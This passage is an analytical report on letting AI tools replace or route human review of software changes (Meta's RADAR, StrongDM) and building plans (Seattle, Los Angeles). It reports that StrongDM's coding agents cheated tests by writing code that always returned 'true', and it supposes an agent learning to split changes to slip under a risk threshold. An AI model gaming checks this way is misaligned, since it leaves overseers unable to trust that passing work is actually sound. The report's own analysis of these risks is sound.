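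The data covered 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused an incident. Because incidents were so rare, the researchers adjusted the mix to one harmful change for every five harmless ones. Each training example contained a change's title, code and test plan (the checks its author had run), followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to a 1 coming next. Specialists at Meta investigate every severe incident and identify its cause, so these labels are more reliable than those in most research of this kind, which uses later bug fixes to infer the change that caused the incident.

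The researchers then tested the models on 181,052 later changes, which had caused 305 incidents.

| Share of changes held back, riskiest first | Incidents stopped by holding back changes at random | Older formula | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score is weak as an alarm. Holding back the riskiest tenth of changes would have stopped about 129 incidents but delayed some 18,000 changes, or 140 for each incident. The score is more useful for finding changes that can safely skip human review. The safer half caused about one incident per 2,600 changes, compared with one per 335 in the riskier half.

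Meta has since moved to a larger model, Llama3-70B. Its example target is now that 60% of incident-causing changes should fall in the 10% of changes scored as riskiest.

### Why route reviews by risk?

Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each change and catch 30 of the faults. If the team's risk score is as good as Meta's, about 88 of the faults are in the riskier half. If reviewers skip the safer half, they have 20 minutes for each remaining change. They catch more faults in total if the extra time raises their catch rate on those changes from 30% to more than 34%. At 40%, they catch 35 faults, although nobody reviews the changes that contain the other 12.

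Letting low-risk changes skip review also shortens the queue for the rest. If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 9.5, letting one in five skip review cuts the average time a change spends waiting and under review from two days to 0.4. The real gain is probably smaller, because the changes that skip review tend to be the ones that are quick to review.

The risk that remains in the half of changes a score ranks safer depends on how often changes go wrong overall. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5% of changes released to users at Amazon's Prime Video led to an incident that required a formal report, compared with about 0.2% at Meta. The two companies define incidents differently, but a company can't simply copy Meta's thresholds, because at a 5% rate, even a score that ranked changes as well as Meta's would leave about one bad change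 in 90 in the safer half.

### How a change gets through without a reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system that decides which changes can go through without a reviewer. Meta built it because the lines of code per human-submitted change had more than doubled in a year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

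RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. It then compares each change's score with a cut-off, which Meta expresses as a percentile. A cut-off of 20%, for example, admits only the fifth of changes with the lowest scores. These are the main settings:

| Origin of the change | Score must be in the | Other conditions | If the change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that uses no AI | (no score check) | Engineers have approved the script | It merges without review |
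| An AI task with a strong safety record | Lowest 50% | AI review, no incidents from that task in 60 days, a daily limit | It merges after a delay in which a person can still stop it |
| Other AI-generated changes | Lowest 20% | AI review, an approved source | The same |
| A person | Lowest 5% | AI review, an author with a suitable role and experience | The author can merge it at once, and a colleague reviews it afterwards |

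If a person's change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too.

The cut-off is tightest for people's changes, probably because a person's change could do almost anything, while the automated tasks are narrow. A typical task deletes code that nothing uses any more, and Meta can block a task that has caused trouble.

The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into types. Safe types include documentation, extra tests and reorganising code without changing what the program does. To skip human review, a change must also get a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10 from the AI reviewer and show no sign of risk, such as a possible logic error or security hole. Under this system, an agent could delete an unused payroll function without human review, but a colleague would have to review a new overtime rule because it changes business logic.

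Meta requires human review, whatever the score, for open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

Organisations within Meta set their own cut-offs based on how much risk they accept. One has loosened its cut-off so far that the score no longer restricts automated changes, which leaves the decision mostly to the AI reviewer.

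### What happens to the riskiest changes

A change that fails any of these checks goes to ordinary human review. During a freeze, a change above the risk threshold has to wait unless a manager accepts a reason for releasing it.

For the riskiest 5% of changes, Meta also tested adding an extra reviewer who knew the code. The randomised trial, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026), compared this with the usual process across 15,794 high-risk changes. Developers in the extra-reviewer group who tried to merge without resolving the warning were asked for a reason, but they could still go ahead. They could also resolve the warning by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly.

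The extra step produced 6% more comments and 13% more abandoned changes. The share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold also rose by 9.6%, while the time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. These results are encouraging, and the random assignment shows that the extra step caused them. But the trial didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed, and a lower risk score may not mean a safer change.

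A high score alone gives a reviewer little to act on, so the warning lists reasons, such as earlier incidents in the same files, and suggests remedies, such as a fuller test plan. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) also tested highlighting the two blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily. On changes that had caused outages, these blocks covered the lines responsible 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines. A reviewer could sensibly start with these blocks, but would miss the cause nearly half the time by reading only them.

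### What Meta reported

By the time of the 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The median time that a change spent waiting for review and under review was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes. (Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. That can't be literally true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero.)

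The fiftyfold difference in incidents is partly due to selection, because RADAR handles changes that Meta has already picked for being safe. In the 2023 test data, the safer half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, even without RADAR. Stricter cut-offs and the exclusion of sensitive code would widen that gap. The result is good evidence that the changes Meta lets through rarely cause incidents, but it doesn't show whether human reviewers would have prevented some of those that did occur. A footnote in the paper appears to mean that specialists who examined the incidents thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is relevant evidence, though it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

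Meta's earlier scheme had the opposite result. It let authors merge changes after an AI-assisted self-review, and those changes were reverted at twice the usual rate. The difference may be due to the kinds of change each scheme admitted.

A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. If changes merged without human review caused one incident per 2,600 and human review halved that rate, Meta would need about 240,000 changes across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR has already merged more than that, but the test would require people to review about 120,000 changes that Meta thinks they can skip.

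Meta also loosened one cut-off from the lowest 25% of scores to the lowest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable and that RADAR now approves 60% of eligible changes. They don't give the approval rate before the change, and other parts of the system were changing too, so the effect of the looser cut-off is unclear.

### Objections to trusting the score

#### Rare but severe failures

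The score estimates how likely an incident is, but not how much damage it would do. Suppose a change has one chance in 2,600 of causing an incident that takes 10,000 hours to fix. The expected loss is nearly four hours, so a 20-minute review is worthwhile even if it catches only one such fault in ten.

Meta's exclusions partly address this objection, because they depend on what the code does as well as on its score. A payroll company could require human review for every change to pay calculations. Releasing changes to a few users first also limits the damage, provided someone notices the fault. It therefore works well for crashes but badly for less visible faults, such as an overtime rule that underpays night workers. For some work, the law or a project's own rules require human review regardless of risk.

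#### Incidents that reviewers prevented

A type of change can also look safe in historical data because careful reviewers caught its problems. Suppose 50 payroll changes would each have caused an incident without review, and reviewers caught 49 of them. The training data contain only one incident, so payroll changes get low risk scores. If the company then stops reviewing them, a similar set of changes could cause 50 incidents.

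Tests and AI reviewers would catch some of these faults, but a company can't tell how many from a score trained on reviewed code. It can find out by removing human review from one type of change at a time, while people still review a random sample of those changes.

#### Code written by AI

Abreu and colleagues trained and tested their models on changes from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were common. They warned that the models might perform worse over time and need retraining. Some of the older formula's inputs may also be less informative now. An author's experience with a file is a weaker sign of safety if an agent wrote the change and the author barely read it.

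RADAR's low incident rate is reassuring here because many of its changes come from AI agents. But the score is only one of several checks in RADAR, so the rate doesn't show how well the score ranks AI-written code. Meta could test this by repeating the 2023 exercise on recent AI-written changes alone.

If a company calculates a percentile cut-off from its current changes, the same share of changes will always skip review, however risky they become. If AI drafting doubled the risk of every change, the same number would still skip review and cause twice as many incidents. The company therefore also needs a limit on the actual incident rate and a rule that tightens the cut-off when the rate exceeds that limit.

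#### Splitting changes to stay under the threshold

If changes with a risk below 0.3% can skip review, an author can split a change with a 1% risk into five parts, each with a risk of 0.2%. All five parts then go through without review, although their combined risk is still about 1%.

An author might split a change innocently, because Meta's warning recommends "incremental smaller changes" when a change is unusually long. This is often good advice, since small changes are easier to test and undo, but splitting is a problem when it lowers the risk score more than the risk itself. He et al. found no sign that developers split their work to meet the target for merged changes, but those developers had no risk threshold to get under. An agent told to get its work merged quickly might learn by trial and error that splitting lowers the score.

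RADAR limits how many changes each automated task can merge in a day, but the limit can be as high as 2,000, so it wouldn't stop anyone from splitting one change into five. A company could instead add up the scores of all changes that belong to the same task and apply the threshold to the total.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Companies can also route changes by simple rules about who wrote them or which system they affect. Amazon reportedly considered both after a series of outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours.

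The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), relays the report and Amazon's denial but doesn't independently confirm the report. In its own statement, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

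There is more evidence for a rule based on the system being changed. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day programme in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews for each change. Such a rule would be consistent with Amazon's denial, because it would apply whether or not the engineer had used AI. After an earlier incident in its cloud business, Amazon said publicly that it was adding "mandatory peer review for production access".

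A rule based on the system also seems better than one based on whether work is labeled AI-assisted. The engineer who followed the bad advice might not have used that label, so a rule that depended on it could easily have missed the work. At a company where AI writes 90% of changes, such a rule would also send nearly everything by junior and mid-level engineers to a few senior people. A list of critical systems avoids both problems, although two reviews per change can double the reviewing work on those systems.

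### StrongDM's ban on human code review

StrongDM, whose software controls who can use a company's computer systems, took the opposite approach. The rules of its three-person AI team forbid people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). People instead decide what the software should do and correct the process when it goes wrong.

The team's agents soon found ways to cheat on ordinary tests, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A scenario might have a new employee ask for access to the payroll system and get it only after a manager agrees. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Agents also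 built working imitations of Slack, Okta and other services the software connects to, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team. Willison, a software developer who visited in October 2025, was impressed but had doubts about the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. That minimum would pay for ten hours of human review at $100 an hour.

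Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the AI models that write the code and those that judge it may miss the same errors. It also warns that if the software fails, nobody will have read the code responsible, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. StrongDM could partly answer the second objection by having a named engineer sign for each specification and set of scenarios. The record would then show what that engineer had checked, but not that anyone understood the code.

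McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects or incidents, so we can't tell whether the method works better or worse than human review. A high satisfaction score is evidence only about the situations the scenarios cover. If no scenario includes an employee who changes departments, a million successful runs don't show whether that person keeps access they should have lost.

### How to audit changes that no person read

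Any company that lets changes through without human review needs to estimate how many faults get in. Incident counts arrive late and leave out faults that nobody has noticed. Three kinds of audit can give an earlier estimate.

#### Re-examining a random sample

Suppose 10,000 changes have gone through without human review. The company picks 300 at random, engineers examine them carefully, and none is bad. If a share *p* of all the changes were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

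(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of changes are bad, the chance of finding none in an audit of 300 is about 5%. A clean audit of that size therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of changes are bad. When engineers find no bad changes, they can estimate this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number examined. Out of 10,000 changes, a 1% bound still allows for nearly 100 bad ones. If the engineers find one bad change among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 160 changes.

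The method assumes that the sample is random and that the engineers recognise every bad change. If they recognise only 70%, the 300 audits count as only about 210, and the upper bound for a clean result rises from 1% to 1.4%. The result also applies only to the process that produced those changes, so if the company adopts a new AI model or loosens the cut-off, it has to start the audits again.

Random audits are poor at detecting rare failures. Showing that fewer than one change in 1,000 is bad takes about 3,000 audits with no bad results, or 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Severe incidents occurred in about one in 2,600 of the safer half of Meta's changes, and showing that a rate is below that level takes about 7,800 audits with no bad results. Audits can show whether ordinary faults are common, but protection against rare disasters has to come from excluding dangerous code from unreviewed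 release and being able to undo a change quickly.

#### Planting known defects

One way to measure the 70% in that example is to plant known defects among the changes and count how many the engineers find. Programmers used this method in the 1970s, having borrowed it from a radar system, where it was used to keep operators alert.

Suppose the engineers find 14 of 20 planted defects, or 70%, along with 35 real ones. If they find real defects at the same rate, the changes contained about

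35 ÷ 0.7 = 50

real defects, and 15 remain undiscovered.

This assumes that the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones, which is hard to arrange. People tend to plant self-contained mistakes, such as a reversed comparison, but a real defect may come from a misunderstanding spread across several files. If the engineers find only 35% of real defects while finding 70% of planted ones, the true total is 100. Copies of past defects are more realistic than invented ones. The engineers must not know which defects are planted, and somebody has to keep a list of them and remove them all before release.

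Twenty planted defects also give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 14 found, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so there could be between about 40 and 77 real defects.

#### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also compare what two reviewers find in the same changes, without planting anything. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many of those turn up in a second catch.

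Suppose an AI reviewer finds 40 defects, a person finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The AI reviewer found 24 of the person's 30 defects, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all defects, the total is

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

Together the two found 46 different defects (40 + 30 − 24), so an estimated 4 remain.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers examined the same changes and that someone has confirmed every defect and matched the two lists correctly. Above all, it assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent, meaning the AI reviewer is just as likely to find a defect the person missed as one the person found.

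Shared blind spots break that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the changes contain another 20 defects that neither reviewer could have found in the code, such as misreadings of the labour agreement. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 defects with 24 in common, so the formula would still give 50, but the true total would be 70, with 24 defects undiscovered instead of 4. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some defects are easier to find than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as though they have found nearly everything.

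The person must also work without seeing the AI's comments. Suppose they read the comments and add six defects that the AI found and they had missed. Their list grows to 36 and the overlap to 30, so the estimated total falls to 48 (40 × 36 ÷ 30). Only 2 defects now seem to remain unfound, although nobody has found anything new.

The company can make the two reviews more independent by giving the human reviewer information the AI reviewer lacked, such as the labour agreement itself. Even then, it should treat the 4 remaining defects as a low estimate.

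## AI checks of building plans in Seattle and Los Angeles

Building departments check plans against published zoning and building codes, whereas software reviewers often have no written standard to check a change against. Many zoning and building rules are simple enough for a computer to apply, such as a minimum hallway width or a maximum height. Seattle and Los Angeles have both tried AI tools that check a plan against such rules before the applicant files it.

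### How a plan gets through a city

Suppose a homeowner in Seattle wants to build a cottage behind her house. Her architect submits forms, reports and drawings to the city's permitting department. Staff begin with *intake screening*, mainly to check that the application has every document this kind of project needs and that each document contains the required information. They can send the application back if, for example, a site plan has no scale.

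The next stage is *plan review*, in which specialists in zoning, structure, drainage, energy and other subjects check whether the design complies with the codes. They send the architect a list of corrections and check the revised drawings when she resubmits them. The city issues the permit once every team has approved the drawings and the applicant has paid the fees.

Most of the delay comes from repeated rounds of screening and review. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, published in June 2026, states that a typical small housing project goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review. Each round takes about a month, including the applicant's time to make corrections.

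An average of six teams work in parallel during plan review, so the review takes as long as the slowest team. If zoning takes 10 days and drainage takes 30, a tool that made the zoning review instant would not get the corrections back to the architect any sooner.

Many applications arrive with faults the applicant could have fixed. The City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process* reports that 50–70% of applications were incomplete or incorrect, based on thousands of the city's correction letters. Seattle therefore tested pre-review, in which applicants would run their plans through an AI tool called CivCheck before submitting them.

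### What Seattle tested

CivCheck first uses AI to convert PDF drawings and forms into structured data, such as a list of rooms with their dimensions. It then uses fixed rules to check the data against the city's requirements, so the same data always produce the same answer.

The test ran from March to October 2025 and covered townhouses, single-family houses and smaller homes on the same lot, such as the cottage. It used 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks that the participants thought a computer could make. The completeness checks look for problems such as missing reports, unsigned forms and illegible text. Of the compliance checks, 20 are about zoning, 18 about rooms, 14 about fire and smoke protection, and 13 about exits, stairs and guards. Only two are listed as "structural", and they cover design criteria and foundation drainage.

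CivCheck's employees loaded real applications into the tool, and at least 14 city employees checked the results. No applicant used the tool on a live application, so the test could show how often the tool and city staff gave the same answer, but not whether applicants would correct what the tool flagged.

### What the 87% measures

For the completeness test, CivCheck examined the original versions of 29 applications that had since passed intake. City staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting those original versions.

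| Reasons for rejection logged by staff | Number |
|---|---|
| CivCheck also found it | 48 |
| CivCheck had a check for it but missed it | 7 |
| None of the 34 checks covered it | 35 |

CivCheck found 48 of the 55 reasons that the checks covered, which is the reported 87%. It found 53% of all 90 reasons. The city calls the 87% figure "accuracy", but it is recall, the share of the reasons found by staff that CivCheck also found. With only 55 reasons in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from about 76% to 94%.

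The difference between 87% and 53% matters because an applicant avoids a round only if the tool catches every reason for rejection. These applications had about three each. If the tool has a 53% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it catches all three only 15% of the time. With rules for every kind of error and the same 87% recall, that would rise to about 66%. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) also concludes that coverage matters as much as accuracy.

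CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey. The rules normally required one in all four cases, but the staff member screening the application had waived it. One project was on a steep site, but all the work was inside an existing basement, and the city's geotechnical team agreed that the slopes didn't matter. The tool had applied the rule correctly, but acting on its flag would have made the owner pay for a survey she didn't need.

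If those four were CivCheck's only extra flags, its precision was 92% (48 of 52). The report mentions no error that CivCheck found and the staff missed.

### What the 92% measures

The compliance test covered 57 applications that were still in plan review. Reviewers did their normal review before looking at CivCheck's answers, which reduced the risk that the tool would influence them. CivCheck made 1,262 checks, or about 22 per plan, presumably because many of the 67 rules (those for garages, for example) did not apply to every building.

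The City of Seattle measured how often reviewers agreed with CivCheck in two ways. The first counts every check that received no feedback from a reviewer as agreement. Reviewers gave feedback on 86 checks, so the other 1,176, or 93%, count as agreed. The second compares CivCheck's answers with the reviewers' final decisions, which matched 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of checks, CivCheck passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something the reviewer approved.

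If the disagreement rate and the feedback count both cover all 1,262 checks, reviewers left at least 19 disagreements without comment. The 8.3% rate amounts to about 105 checks, but reviewers gave feedback on only 86. As in code review, a lack of comment did not reliably mean agreement.

The comparison with final decisions is the better measure, but it does not show whether the reviewer was right. If the cottage's stairs lack a required handrail and both the tool and the reviewer miss it, the check counts as agreement. Reviewers may also interpret the same rule differently, and the city did not report how often two of them would agree on the same plan.

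CivCheck also adjusted its checks during the test to match the reviewers' interpretations, and agreement improved. This is sensible when the reviewers read the code correctly, but when they misread it, the tool repeats their mistake and its score still rises. To measure correctness, the city could have senior reviewers decide a sample of checks from the text of the code, without seeing any earlier answers. The sample would have to include checks on which the tool and the first reviewer agreed.

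A tool can also reach high agreement simply because most items comply. If 10% of items need correcting, a tool that passes everything will match reviewers' decisions 90% of the time. The city does not report how many of the 1,262 items needed correcting, so the same error rates could come from a poor tool or a fairly good one.

| If this share of items needed correcting | CivCheck caught this share of them | Reviewers upheld this share of its flags |
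|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 65% |
| 20% | 68% | 88% |
| 30% | 79% | 93% |

The bottom row may be the most accurate. The figures in an appendix on common errors average about eight errors per plan in the applications sampled, which would be roughly a third of 22 checks. But the city doesn't explain how it chose that sample, and those plans may have been worse than most.

### The cost of finding and settling disputes

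At 22 checks per plan, a disagreement rate of about 8% means about two disputed items. If all 67 checks applied, there would be five or six, including about four violations that the tool had passed and one needless flag. A reviewer might settle each in ten minutes, or just under an hour in total, but would need much longer to find them because nobody knows which of the 67 answers are wrong.

Suppose 20% of the items need correcting and a reviewer takes three minutes to verify each answer. Checking the tool's roughly 10 flags takes half an hour and reveals the one that is needless. The four violations the tool missed are among the 57 items it passed, and checking all of those takes nearly three hours, or about 40 minutes for each violation found. Settling the disputes brings the total to a little over four hours per plan. That is well worth the time if one of the violations is a missing fire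 barrier between two homes, but hard to justify if all of them are garage entrances a few inches too wide.

Seattle's proposal avoids most of this extra work because staff would still do their full review and would find the violations the tool missed as they normally do. But the tool would then save little time within each review, so the benefit has to come from fewer rounds of review. If reviewers came to trust the tool's passes and skipped those items, each review would be quicker, but they would not catch the violations it missed. Some staff had a similar worry, that reviewers would concentrate on the listed items and neglect the rest of the code.

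Needless flags mostly take up the applicant's time. If errors are independent and each check has a 1.9% chance of raising a needless flag, a plan with 22 checks has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one, and a plan with 67 checks has a 72% chance. A rule that every plan must pass every check before submission would therefore hold up many sound designs. Applicants told the city they wanted the tool to be optional, with a way to explain why a requirement didn't apply.

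### The modelled effect on permit times

The city estimated how much time CivCheck could save by recalculating the history of past projects.

| | Without CivCheck | With the pilot's checks | With broader automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Intake: average rounds | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Plan review: median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review: rounds | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

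All these estimates assume that applicants fix everything the tool flags. The 29-day figure for intake, a saving of about 25 days, has the best support because it is based on the errors that CivCheck caught in the 29 applications.

The report's headline figure, a reduction of up to 46 days, comes from the last column, which assumes applicants fix every completeness error before submitting. At 87% recall, the check would miss at least one error in about a third of applications with three errors, and those applications would still go back to the applicant.

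The plan-review estimates are more hypothetical. For the 146-day figure, the city assumed that CivCheck would remove one zoning review and one review by the ordinance and structural team. For the 117-day figure, it assumed that CivCheck would remove a whole round. It then used past projects to estimate the time saved. Neither result depends on how many violations CivCheck caught in the 57 plans.

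The estimates also appear to measure time from when the applicant submits. If the cottage needs a geotechnical report that takes three weeks, the owner waits three weeks for it with or without CivCheck. She saves the time her application would have spent in the city's queue before someone told her the report was missing.

In 2025, the Seattle mayor's office said the AI programme could cut housing review cycles by 50% or more, according to GeekWire. In the model, the checks that Seattle tested produce a cut of 31% at intake and 9% in plan review.

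### Staff views and the city's decision

Of the 13 permit reviewers who answered a survey, 11 agreed that CivCheck helps applicants submit more complete applications. Seven thought it would reduce the number of review rounds, and five were neutral. Most expected faster approvals, but three did not. Reviewers complained that the tool had a clunky interface, opened irrelevant documents by default and couldn't recognise text inside images. Structural reviewers were the most doubtful that AI could assess complex engineering.

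One respondent said that encouraging applicants to use checklists could improve applications with or without AI. The test had no comparison group using an ordinary checklist, so it can't show whether that is true.

The city also interviewed 20 builders, architects, homeowners and others, who broadly welcomed the idea. They saw a prototype with no working AI and none of the compliance checks, so their support is weak evidence of how well the tool performs. One architect worried that the tool would flag plainly compliant projects when it couldn't find the evidence on the drawings.

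Some of the difficulty came from the city's own rules. Participants setting up the completeness checks sometimes struggled to define which projects needed which documents. An experienced screener can resolve an unclear rule case by case, but people have to settle it before software can apply it. Writing down those decisions would help applicants even if the city never bought the software.

The City of Seattle recommended a voluntary live pilot that would check only for completeness. Compliance checks could catch common mistakes, but their effect on permit times was harder to predict, and applicants might take a pass to mean that the city would approve the design. The pilot would need about three-quarters of a full-time product manager's time and new security and AI reviews.

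Money may be the harder problem. The 2026 budget included funds for a pilot, but the city said in its June summary that it was still exploring how to pay for such tools. Packer (2026) reports in *Seattle Permit Fees Get Another Hike Amid Development Slump* that the permitting department gets 91% of its budget from permit fees and was preparing to cut 34 positions. Seattle Agent Magazine's *Mayor Wilson signs executive order to expedite affordable and market-rate housing production* lists the four permitting measures in the housing order that Mayor Katie Wilson signed in August, and AI pre-screening is not among them.

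### Los Angeles used its tool on live applications

The Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025 left thousands of households in and around Los Angeles needing permits to rebuild. California arranged for the city and the county to use eCheck (now called AI PreCheck), a tool from the Australian company Archistar, with philanthropic donors covering the cost. A homeowner or architect uploads the drawings, receives a report and includes it with the permit application.

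Many of the checks concern "like-for-like" rebuilds, which qualify for simpler rules if the new house is no more than 10% larger than the old one. The comparison is easy to automate but needs reliable figures for a house that no longer exists. Gordon (2025), writing on Archistar's website, explains that the company uses a height from mapping data when it can't find past permits for the lot. If the old house was 20 feet tall and the mapping data listed it as 22, the tool would allow 24.2 feet when the true limit is 22. A planner can catch this error only if the report shows where the old height came from.

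#### Vendor staff check the report first

In *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, described software that would check designs "instantly". When Los Angeles County opened its pilot that July, it told residents that results could take up to 10 business days (Los Angeles County, 2025).

Human checking probably explains much of the difference. Archistar says each plan goes through three human reviews at the company before a city or county planner sees it. Gordon says a plan that passes could take six hours, and that the report reaches officials in less than a week. The six-person team had processed nearly 200 plans in about ten weeks, or roughly three per person per week, though it was also training new members.

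These reviews may well make the reports more accurate. But a planner who finds the reports reliable can't tell how well the software would do without Archistar's staff. A defensible report would show which answers a person had changed, who changed them and why.

#### The planner's review and the missing structural checks

A planner still reviews the application after receiving the report. Glenn Kam, a principal planner for the county, says in Archistar's *How the world designs, approves, and builds for the future* (2026) that the tool is useful because it checks all the standards that apply to a house for him. In Altadena, those are the county's general zoning code and three further layers of local standards.

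In Los Angeles, the planner receives the report with the application, whereas Seattle's reviewers finished their own review before seeing CivCheck's answers. The Los Angeles order could save more time, but as in code review, the planner may look only where the tool has looked.

Los Angeles County's public works department uses the tool for fire and life-safety rules, such as those on smoke alarms, stairways and attic ventilation. *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), a set of county slides from a March workshop, lists structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans among the things the tool can't yet check. A house could therefore pass all the tool's checks even if a beam was too weak to hold up the roof. The tool also wouldn't have covered the walkway connections in the Kansas City hotel.

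A homeowner who sees a page of green ticks may not realise that the check excludes some subjects. The report would be safer if it listed them beside the result, so that readers don't mistake a pass on room sizes and alarms for a finding that the house is structurally sound.

#### Has it saved time?

Archistar's chief executive claims the tool saves applicants 50% of the usual time, and its *Faster permit approvals with AI* advertises cuts of "up to 55%". In the company's video, Kam says the tool could "potentially" let him clear a plan in five or six days instead of ten to twelve. His estimate deserves more weight than the marketing because he does the work, but it is one planner's impression rather than a measurement.

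Officials claim less in their public documents. The county's March slides list time savings as a benefit without giving a figure. In *Executive Directive No. 19*, Mayor Bass (2026) ordered the city's building department in April to begin procuring an AI tool that checks plans for completeness and compliance before filing. Bass also asked for data comparing performance before and after the tool arrives, but cited no results from the fire programme.

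For the fire rebuilds, comparing plan-check times from before the fires with those after the AI tool launched would make the tool look effective even if it had no effect, because other reforms had already made the checks faster. The City of Los Angeles (2025) reported in April, before the launch, that its plan checks were taking about six days, half as long as before the fires.

A pre-check also saves less time when reviews are short. For example, a plan that needs two six-day reviews with ten days of corrections between them takes 22 days. Replacing the first review with a five-day pre-check would cut that to 21 days (5 + 10 + 6). If each review took 20 days, the same pre-check would cut the total from 50 days to 35.

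Los Angeles could test its new tool more fairly by offering it to randomly chosen applicants while capacity is limited and comparing them with the rest. The city should measure time from when the first set of drawings is ready, so that the total includes the pre-check. It should also record the number of correction rounds and any violations that inspectors find during construction.

### Making each answer quick to verify

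These tools are best suited to bounded checks, which apply one rule to facts on the drawings and give a yes or no. For example, a reviewer can take one measurement to check whether a hallway is at least 36 inches wide. Checking whether a structure is adequate is not bounded, because it may mean redoing the engineer's calculations.

Bounded checks also let people look for errors in the rule separately from errors in the AI's reading of the drawing. A code specialist can examine a fixed rule once, test it on plans with known answers, and then use it on thousands of applications until the building code changes. A reviewer still has to check the AI's reading of each new drawing, but that is a much smaller job than checking an AI model's general opinion of the plan.

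When the tool can't read a dimension or an exception may apply, it should be able to answer "could not determine" and give the reason. If it can only answer yes or no, it has to turn missing information into a false pass or a needless flag, which is what the architect in Seattle feared.

Each answer should also come with the code section and the place on the drawing. For the cottage, a useful flag would be "Hallway, sheet A2: 34 inches wide, minimum 36, Seattle Residential Code R311.6". With that flag, the architect knows what to change and the reviewer can confirm the problem in seconds. Seattle's list of compliance checks gives a code section and edition for every rule. An investigator would need the edition because the rule may have changed since the city approved the plan. Archistar's reports go through the rules clause by clause and include an interactive drawing.

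Passes need the same evidence because any violations the tool missed are among them. In the example with 67 checks, reducing the time to verify each answer from three minutes to one would cut the time spent checking the 57 passes from nearly three hours to under one hour. For the hallway rule, the report should list every hallway the tool measured. If it highlights only one, the reviewer may confirm that width and miss a narrower hallway upstairs.

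Correcting errors before submission could save whole rounds of review, but it makes version control more important. Suppose the tool passes the cottage's hallway at 36 inches, and the architect then moves a wall to enlarge the bathroom. The report attached to the application now describes an outdated drawing. The tool should stamp each report with the version of every sheet it read, and the city's system should reject a report whose versions don't match the drawings submitted.

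## What a signature certifies for licensed engineers and Linux developers

A licensed engineer, not the AI tool used in Seattle or Los Angeles, checks whether a beam can hold up a roof, then seals and signs the structural drawings. If an AI tool drafted the calculations behind those drawings, the signature is only as reliable as the engineer's own knowledge of them. North Carolina's licensing board specifies what an engineer must know and do before signing such work. Linux developers also sign every change, but their signature originally certified something different.

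### Responsible charge in North Carolina

An engineer in North Carolina may seal only work that they had in responsible charge "through direct control and personal supervision". The state's licensing board, NCBELS, defines this in paragraph (d) of its conduct rules, NCBELS's *21 NCAC 56 .0701 Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), whose current wording took effect in May 2024. An engineer who delegates work must have full professional knowledge of it and control over it. In practice, that means they must:

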